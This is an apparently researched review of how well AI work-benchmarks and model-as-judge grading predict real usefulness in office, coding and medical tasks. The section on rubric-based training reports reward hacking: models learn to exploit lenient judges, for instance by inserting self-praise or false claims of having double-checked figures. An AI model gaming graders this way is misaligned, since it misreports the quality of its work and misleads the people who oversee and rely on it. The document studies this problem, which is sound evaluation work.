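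The instructions around the criteria can matter more than the wording of the criteria. In an exploratory comparison, the same five judges agreed less with physicians when they used HealthBench's official grading template than when they used the plain criteria. Macro-F1 was 0.062 lower with the template, a difference more than twice as large as the largest effect of rewriting the criteria on agreement with people.

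### Errors that change the level and errors that change the order

A simple model shows when a faulty judge will still rank models correctly. Let h be the share of a model's deliverables that are really acceptable, m the share of acceptable work that the judge rejects, and f the share of unacceptable work that it accepts. The judge's score is

h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f.

If m and f are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a better model always gets a higher score, but the scores and the gaps between them can still be badly off. If a judge rejects 10% of good work and accepts 12% of bad work, a model with 6% acceptable work scores 16.7%, and one with 16% scores 24.5%. The better model seems to succeed about 1.5 times as often, when it really succeeds more than 2.5 times as often.

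The ranking can change when the judge's error rate differs between models. If the judge accepts 25% of the weaker model's bad work, perhaps because that model produces more attractive pictures, the weaker model scores 28.9% and ranks above the stronger one.

RLI's figures show that errors vary in this way. For the four older agents, the judge accepted at most 3.4% of the deliverables that humans rejected, even assuming all its acceptances were wrong. It accepted at least 12.4% of them for GPT-5.5 and at least 11.4% for Opus 4.8. The ranking still held because the two models that the judge overrated were also better than the rest. The correlation of 0.90 therefore doesn't assure that the judge would correctly rank a future pair in which the more polished model is worse.

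Judges that favor their own output can distort rankings for the same reason. Sonnet 4.6 gave its own workbooks 84.0% on average, slightly more than the 83.0% it gave those of Opus 4.6, and Krumdick and colleagues found enough evidence of self-bias to leave Sonnet out of one of their comparisons. The judge was also too generous to other models, which inflated their scores. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, whereas human graders gave it 70.9% on their ten. Human graders gave the professionals 77.2%, so comparing that score with the judge's 87.5% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 had beaten them.

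GDPval-AA, the outside version of GDPval with a model as judge, avoids claims about levels by giving only relative ratings. The judge compares the deliverables of two AI models on the same task, with no human deliverable in the comparison. The results become Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

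1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means the judge should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a rating on its own doesn't measure quality. A lead of 200 points could separate two models whose work is excellent or two whose work no client would accept. Ratings also can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals, so GDPval-AA can't extend the series that ended at 84.9%.

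The advantage of rating models against each other is that the scale has no ceiling. Once models win most comparisons with professionals, those comparisons are little help in identifying the best model, but strong models can still be compared with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. To connect the ratings to human work again, someone would have to include the professionals' deliverables in the same comparisons. The judge would then have to treat human and AI work alike, and any preference it has for one company's models would still affect the ratings.

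## Public tasks and training toward the score

Experts who checked the first APEX-Agents judge on work by three models found that it was right 98.5% of the time. That figure describes the judge's accuracy on the answers those experts saw. If a developer trains a model with the same judge, or a similar one, the model's answers shift toward whatever the judge rewards, including answers it wrongly marks as correct.

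Suppose a judge is always right about memos, except that it accepts any memo in which the author claims to have double-checked the figures. A model writes good memos 30% of the time and makes this claim in 3% of its memos, good and bad alike. The judge wrongly accepts 0.7 × 3% = 2.1% of the memos, so it agrees with experts on about 98% of them. The developer then trains the model with this judge, and the model learns to make the claim in every memo. The model's score rises from 32% to 100%, but still only 30% of its memos are good, so the judge is now wrong about 70% of them.

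Developers often use benchmarks such as HealthBench or APEX to check whether training worked. If the benchmark's judge makes the same mistakes as the judge used in training, the benchmark will show gains that aren't real.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. With rubrics, each training step has four parts:

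1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge marks each criterion in the request's rubric as met or not met.
3. A program adds up the points for each answer and divides by the points available. The result is the answer's reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

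A common algorithm, GRPO, measures how far each answer is from the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the best has an advantage of about +1.4. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, so a judge that overscores every answer by the same amount does no harm. But if the best answer earned its extra 0.1 because the judge misread a criterion, the model learns to write more answers that the judge misreads.

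*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, describes it as an extension of training on problems with checkable answers. Grading a mathematics problem is the special case where the rubric has one criterion, that the answer matches the known solution. Longer rubrics make it possible to train models on medical advice or legal memos, where no single answer is correct. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that the reward has to be most accurate among the highest-scoring answers, because training moves the model toward them. A judge can therefore be bad for training even if it reliably tells terrible answers from average ones.

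### The training judge's score keeps rising

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the training with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers but did not influence the training.

The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria on the untrained model's answers, by the panel's majority verdict. During training, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had started to credit in the previous 25 steps. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end, so most of the apparent improvement at that stage was false. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

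The model's HealthBench score shows the same pattern. With the weak judge, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger judge it was still rising when training ended. The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a wider gap in a similar experiment. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to HealthBench's hardest questions, which were not in the training data. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. By then the two were 44 points apart, compared with 29 earlier in training. A judge that is too generous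 by a constant amount could explain a constant gap, but not one score falling while the other rises. Sonnet costs 20 times as much to run, so developers are tempted to train with the cheaper judge.

As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues ignored a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

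In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in a judge to see how a model discovers them. In one run, the judge gave a bonus for self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the planted preference, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Such a preference is also hard to spot by checking the judge against experts, because it initially rewards mostly good work.

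The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench questions before training. Training with the unaltered judge raised its score to 47.4, while training instead with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

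The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it contained nothing harmful. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench are more balanced, but 76% of their weight still goes to rewarding content that is present.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that scores on two parts of HealthBench can move in opposite directions. The researchers trained a small model on other medical questions for 300 steps. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, the usual headline figure, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the benchmark's general consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria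 for that case.

The researchers blame the way the points add up. Before any training, they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria.

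Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. OpenAI's length adjustment would probably have caught this model because its answers had become four times as long, but a model could also learn to leave the key advice out of a short answer.

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and models did all the grading. They therefore don't show how large the effect is when frontier models are trained, or whether clinicians would see the same decline.

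### Gains that human experts confirmed

Two studies that did ask human experts found real improvements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. However, the trained model's plans won only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility and 43.7% on clarity.

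Goel and colleagues had limited the plans to 750 words, and they stopped training early. After about step 120, the training judge's score kept rising, but the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from it. They chose the model from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from the later stage. A company training the best model available may have no stronger judge to compare against, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts for these checks.

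Their study also gives reason to be cautious about findings that rest on model judges alone. Three frontier models given the same instructions as the experts reached a kappa of only 0.297 against the experts' majority verdicts.

In *ResidencyRL* (2026), Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google trained a model through simulated consultations with patients played by another model. An automated judge scored its diagnosis, treatment plan, communication and notes, and penalized dangerous mistakes. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. They judged the consultations as a whole, so they could notice faults the rubric left out. Liévin and colleagues say the model still needs testing in real clinical work.

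Both studies show that training on rubrics can produce work that experts prefer. How much of a given gain is real depends on the judge, the rubric and when training stops, and can't be determined from the training judge's score.

### Which tasks are public

A developer can train directly on any public task. The five benchmarks differ greatly in how much they keep private, and some calculate their headline scores from the public part.

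| Benchmark | Public | Private | Headline score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 10 projects | 230 projects | Mostly private projects |
| GDPval | 220 tasks | 1,100 tasks | The public tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | The Diamond subset | The remaining jobs | Diamond, in the latest results |
| HealthBench | All 5,000 conversations, with rubrics | None | Public conversations |
| APEX-v1-extended | 100 separate cases | All 400 scored cases | Private cases |
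| APEX-Agents 1.1 | All 240 tasks, with rubrics | None | Public tasks |

GDPval's best-known results come from its 220 public tasks, so its 1,100 private tasks do little to protect those results from training toward the score. OpenAI could check for this problem by publishing scores on both sets.

Some researchers have openly trained on these benchmarks. *ARCANE* (2025), a study of AI agents that write rubrics for other agents, used 175 of GDPval's public tasks for training and 44 for testing. Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench. Ye and colleagues did too, using the physicians' own criteria as the reward, according to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026). This is legitimate research, but a model can't be fairly tested on tasks it was trained on.

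There seems to be no documented case of a large developer training a flagship model on the scored tasks of these five benchmarks. But large developers don't seem to have disclosed whether they train on similar tasks or which judges they use.

### What private tasks and human graders prevent

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark by memorising answers, practising on similar tasks or learning what the judge rewards. Private tasks and human graders guard against different kinds of advantage.

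| What the model has learned | Do private tasks prevent it? | Do human graders prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the scored tasks | Yes, unless the tasks leak | No, because a good memorised answer still looks good |
| How to do similar tasks | No | No |
| What an automated judge likes | No | Mostly |

Private tasks can leak, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. The Remote Labor Index also includes 33 projects found online, so some of the finished work may have been in training data. However, GPT-5.1 scored 11 points lower on APEX's public cases than on its private ones, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce.

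Practice on similar tasks is harder to judge, because it can teach real skills. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) describes training a small model on about 4,000 artificial office tasks. A judge that opened each file with tools would have been too slow for training, so the researchers used a simpler one. *WorkGenesis* (2026) builds simulated workplaces for training, then tests agents on outside versions of GDPval and APEX-Agents. If this training makes agents better at finding the right file, an employer benefits too, but if they only get better at tasks with one prompt, a tidy folder and a rubric, their benchmark scores rise more than their usefulness does.

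Models often write the rubrics for such training, and these rubrics may be poor targets. Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions until they met every criterion in a model-written rubric. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. Rubrics by two other models produced no significant gain. Editing the answers to fail the model-written rubrics made them fail 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written rubrics may therefore be better for detecting that a model has become worse than for improving it. Training a model on these rubrics might have different effects, since the experiment only involved editing answers.

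Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from learning a judge's preferences. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model had never trained on the HealthBench questions, but the training judge still overrated its answers to them. Human graders protect against this much better because they don't share all of a model's blind spots. But people have preferences too, and a developer could train a model to produce the polished layouts that GDPval's experts may have rewarded. Of the five benchmarks, only the Remote Labor Index has mostly private tasks and uses human graders for its headline score.

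### Who runs the test

OpenAI built GDPval, SWE-Lancer and HealthBench, trains models that compete on them and publishes the results. It can therefore choose the test setup and when to stop reporting a benchmark, and its staff know the private tasks. Its record doesn't suggest crude favoritism, since a competitor's model ranked highest in the first GDPval study and the length adjustment lowers OpenAI's own HealthBench scores. But readers can't check its unpublished "GDPval v2".

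Outside evaluators have less reason to favor a particular model, although they can have other interests, such as Mercor's business selling training data. They often depend on public tasks, which developers can train on. If they use an automated judge, its scores can be misleading for a model trained with a similar judge.

Developers who run the public tasks themselves can report different measures under the name GDPval. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports a win rate of 78.8% for a team of agents and 69.5% for a single agent. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) leaves out 19 of the 220 tasks and reports a rubric score instead of a win-or-tie rate. *WorkGenesis* uses Elo ratings, some of which its makers calculated themselves. These results cannot be compared with one another or with those from the original expert comparisons.

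The choice of judge matters more when the result is meant to show that training worked. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini both to supply rewards during training and to grade the trained model on GDPval's public tasks. The training tasks were different, which rules out memorised answers, but a gain could still come partly from learning to produce what GPT-5.4 Mini scores highly.

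*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, used a small grader for training but reported HealthBench scores from GPT-4.1. It also compared both graders' verdicts with doctors' and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them more often. Any developer could do the same at little cost, and could also have experts compare a sample of the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

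## The same models across benchmarks and in actual use

GPT-5.2's scores on the five benchmark families range from 2.5% to about 75%, so it could be described as a match for professionals or as nearly useless, depending on the benchmark cited. It passed 74.6% of SWE-Lancer's Diamond coding jobs, won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons and earned 60.7% of the points on HealthBench before the length adjustment. It also passed 23.0% of the original APEX-Agents tasks and completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

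### The scores side by side

The table covers the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compared in February 2026. The APEX-Agents scores come from Vidgen and colleagues, except for the Opus 4.6 score, which Brand and Burnham report.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | APEX-Agents, original version | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% (Pro version 74%) | 23.0% | 2.5% |
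| Grok 4 | – | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 18.4% | 1.25% |
| Opus 4.5 | – | 18.4% | 3.75% |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 30% | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | 6.3% |

Brand and Burnham thought Opus 4.6 might score above 74% in an official GDPval test, because it was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA. If so, its GDPval and RLI scores would be about 70 points apart, much like GPT-5.2's.

APEX-Agents and RLI rank the six models they share in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.6. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks agree, because a correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-5.2 scores higher than Opus 4.5 on APEX-Agents and lower on RLI, but the RLI difference is only three projects.

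Improvement from one model to the next is often more informative than a score itself, because both models face the same tasks. One way to measure it is by the change in the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the odds rose 3.9-fold on GDPval but only 1.3-fold on APEX-Agents. On RLI they rose about 1.5-fold, from four projects to six, which could be luck. Mercor's experts had also made the APEX-Agents tasks harder by trying them on GPT-5, so the true gain there may be even smaller.

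Part of the difference may come from how the testers ran the models. OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's GDPval score at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, while Vidgen and colleagues used "high".

The late-2026 models have fewer benchmarks in common. Fable 5 leads RLI with 15.8% and scored 60.9 on HealthBench Professional, but seems to have no official score on GDPval or APEX-Agents. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 68.6% on APEX-Agents 1.1 and 56.6 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.5 is the newest model with scores on both GDPval and RLI, and its two scores are almost 79 points apart.

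### Why the scores differ so much

The benchmarks differ in what the model must produce, how long the work takes a person, how good the work has to be, what information the model gets, what software it runs in and who grades it. A few overall scores aren't enough to determine which of these factors explain the differences in a model's results. But some experiments change one factor and keep the rest mostly the same.

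**The success threshold** is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can score the same answers in two ways. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 met 38.7% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 23.0% of tasks, so the all-or-nothing rule lowers its score by about 16 points. The gap was larger on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, where Clark reports that Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit and 20.6% without it.

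Even with partial credit, GPT-5.2 would score 32 points below its GDPval result. The threshold also explains little of the gap between GDPval and RLI, since both count work that is at least as good as a professional's. RLI also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work, but this matters only when the freelancer's own work was unacceptable, and RLI includes only projects in which the freelancer succeeded.

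GPT-5.2 does far worse on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones, so task length, a popular explanation, doesn't account for that gap. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, estimated that the odds of AI success on written work fall by about 24% when a task takes people ten times as long.

RLI's average project takes about 4.1 times as long as GDPval's average task. By that estimate, the extra length would lower the log-odds by 0.27 × log₁₀(4.1) ≈ 0.17, reducing GPT-5.2's score from 71% to about 67%. METR found a slope four times as steep on research and software tasks, which would still leave the score at 56%. Both slopes come from other kinds of work, but length would have to matter far more here to bring the score down to 2.5%.

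**The information supplied** can't explain the gap between GDPval and RLI either, because both give the model only what it needs. It may explain some of the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents, where the model has to search through irrelevant files and can't use the web. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI cut context from the prompts, so missing information can lower scores. Running APEX-Agents with only the relevant files would measure the effect, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

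The scaffold lowered early RLI scores, but probably not by much. Even with the Center for AI Safety's much better July setup, GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the projects.

**The grader** can change a score considerably. RLI's automated judge, for example, inflated GPT-5.5's score to 17.9%. But even that is 67 points below the model's GDPval score, and people graded the headline results on RLI and at least the early ones on GDPval. On APEX-Agents, experts applying the same rubrics as the judge would reach nearly the same verdicts, but they might not if they compared whole answers with a professional's, as in GDPval.

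**Output type** is therefore the most likely main cause of the gap between GDPval and RLI. GDPval mostly calls for text and office documents, while RLI calls for video, 3D models and sound. In one RLI project, the client supplied only a voice recording and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In one of the scaffolds used at RLI's launch, language models made videos with Google's Veo 3, so their scores also reflected Veo's difficulty rendering text. Within APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 scored 7.2 points lower when it had to produce a file, even though files such as spreadsheets are much closer to text than animations are.

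The data can't separate the effect of output type from the effect of task selection. RLI excludes writing, and Mercor's experts revised tasks that models completed easily, whereas OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their total pay. The low scores on RLI and APEX-Agents are therefore partly due to the selection of work that models do badly. Adding writing projects to RLI and publishing scores for each type of work would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

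### Experienced workers rate written answers

Mertens and colleagues tested models only on text tasks, across far more occupations than GDPval covers. They started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET and kept the 62.6% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 turned these into specific requests of about 150 words and checked that a model could answer each one in text, without other materials. Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 then answered each request in up to 700 words.

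People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. They did not know that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant it was better than that. The published results cover 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60% of the answers got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8 and 27% got a 9.

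The minimum standard is close to the gold measure because it measures whether someone could use the work as is. The results support GDPval's claim that models often match professionals on written work. They also fit the view that output type explains much of RLI's difficulty, since even these older and often smaller models did well when they only had to write.

The 60% applies only to tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, not to all work. If every task screened out counted as a failure, the figure would be 0.626 × 60%, or about 38%. Even that overstates what models can do, because most of the remaining tasks involve text only in part. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69.0%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The study tested only the written part of a repairer's job, so these rates don't show that models are better at repair than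 at legal work.

The ratings have other weaknesses. One person rated all five answers to a request, so the study can't show how often two raters would agree. Raters also put the average computing task at 20 hours, but a 150-word request and a 700-word answer can hardly represent that much work. If they reported the time for a whole project instead of the part described, task length would seem to matter less than it does. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical reported time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's slope, which they find implausible.

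They estimate that the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They also report that the length of task a model can handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Each doubling requires a gain of only about two percentage points in the success rate, because the success rate barely falls as tasks get longer.

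### More code, slightly more releases and no more downloads

A benchmark ends when the model hands over its work, but a company still has to review that work, combine it with other work and find someone who wants it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect remains after these steps. They followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

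The table shows the effects about half a year after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together, all the tools, including agents that work on their own, increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Among the agents that work alongside the developer, releases rose by 29% with Anthropic's Claude Code, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's tools were close to zero.

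Bottlenecks can produce this pattern. Suppose a release takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the release still takes 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 hours, so the developer can ship only 47% more releases in the same time. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort in the later steps.

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two coding products without AI. The long-run effect on commits was zero for one and 23% for the other, far below the 109% for AI agents.

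They then looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A larger share of new apps had almost no users. The data can't show whether the apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly says that the rise in public coding activity doesn't establish how much more usable software exists.

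These results are compatible with high scores on SWE-Lancer, where a client had already asked for each job. They weaken the claim that a model which can do most coding jobs will increase the amount of useful software to a similar degree. But they leave out software that companies build for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

### One company doubles its merged code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

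Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared how output changed when developers started using AI with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size is uncertain because one alternative method found no significant effect of adoption.

Merged code is closer to the gold measure than code that passes a test, because the company has decided to use it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others, and developers didn't have to undo a larger share of them. This looks better than METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. However, the company's developers could choose what to submit and improve it after comments, which METR's agents couldn't do.

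Pull requests also became easier to merge. Their number tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. At this company, automated reviewers took over much of the checking of AI output, which Brand and Burnham had expected to take up a larger share of workers' time.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers had split their work to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also say their data doesn't show what the extra code was worth. The gain came mainly from newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in those created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A company could not tell from an average score on a coding benchmark which result to expect.

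The study also shows how hard it is to attribute better results to better models. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three releases of Anthropic's models, then repeated the test with an invented release date. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of coding agents grew around major model launches, and they credit the models more than the developers' growing experience. In both settings people were also using the tools more heavily over time, so the models' share of the gain remains uncertain.

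### The same model with the public and with clinicians

A model can give good medical answers without helping the person who asks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read up to two medical scenarios, listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

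When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with at most 44.2% for the people using them, who did no better than the control group.

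Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

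This limits what a HealthBench score can show. HealthBench rewards a model for asking about missing details, which would have helped here, but it grades a reply that nobody has to understand or act on. The result also depends on who uses the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, versus 32.4% for those without one.

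Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied GPT-4o with working clinicians at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda built the model into its patient records as a safety check that reviewed clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only for serious concerns. The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and independent physicians looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

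The evidence that patients got better is much weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The physicians also judged the visits from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce the errors they see by more than it improves care. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, which is another reason to repeat the study independently.

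Korom and colleagues also had models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Like the physicians' grades, they showed that the tool helped, but they overstated by how much. The automated judge for RLI made the same kind of mistake about the newest models.

GPT-4o won or tied only about one in seven of its GDPval comparisons, yet it seems to have helped Penda's clinicians, because a model can catch some of a professional's mistakes without being as good overall. The same model gave members of the public no measurable advantage over their usual sources. The difference probably comes from what each group knew and how the software supplied the information. Clinicians had to click to open Penda's earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

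### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

In a rare direct comparison, Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that covered the conditions in their scenarios. A model's accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did using that model on the matching scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

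They also replaced the human participants with models that played patients. These simulated users did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. This is a reason for caution about HealthBench, since models generated most of its conversations, but the experiment didn't test HealthBench itself.

Because the comparison covers three models and ten scenarios, it mainly tests whether a model's score on a topic predicts how well people do with it on that topic. An employer choosing a model would instead want to know whether people do better with the model that scores higher overall. Three models are too few to show this, because even unrelated scores would rank three models in the same order as the outcomes one time in six.

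No published study seems to have correlated scores on GDPval, RLI, SWE-Lancer, HealthBench or APEX with results in real work across a range of models. Field studies can't fill this gap because the medical ones that name their models used systems that were already old by late 2026, and the coding ones mix several models and tools. In most of these studies, people also chose when to use AI, corrected its work or ignored its advice, whereas the benchmarks mostly score models working alone.

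A direct test would randomly assign comparable workers to about a dozen models with different benchmark scores, give them the same software, and record which deliverables clients accept and pay for. One obstacle is that an employer would have to assign some workers to models it expects to be worse.
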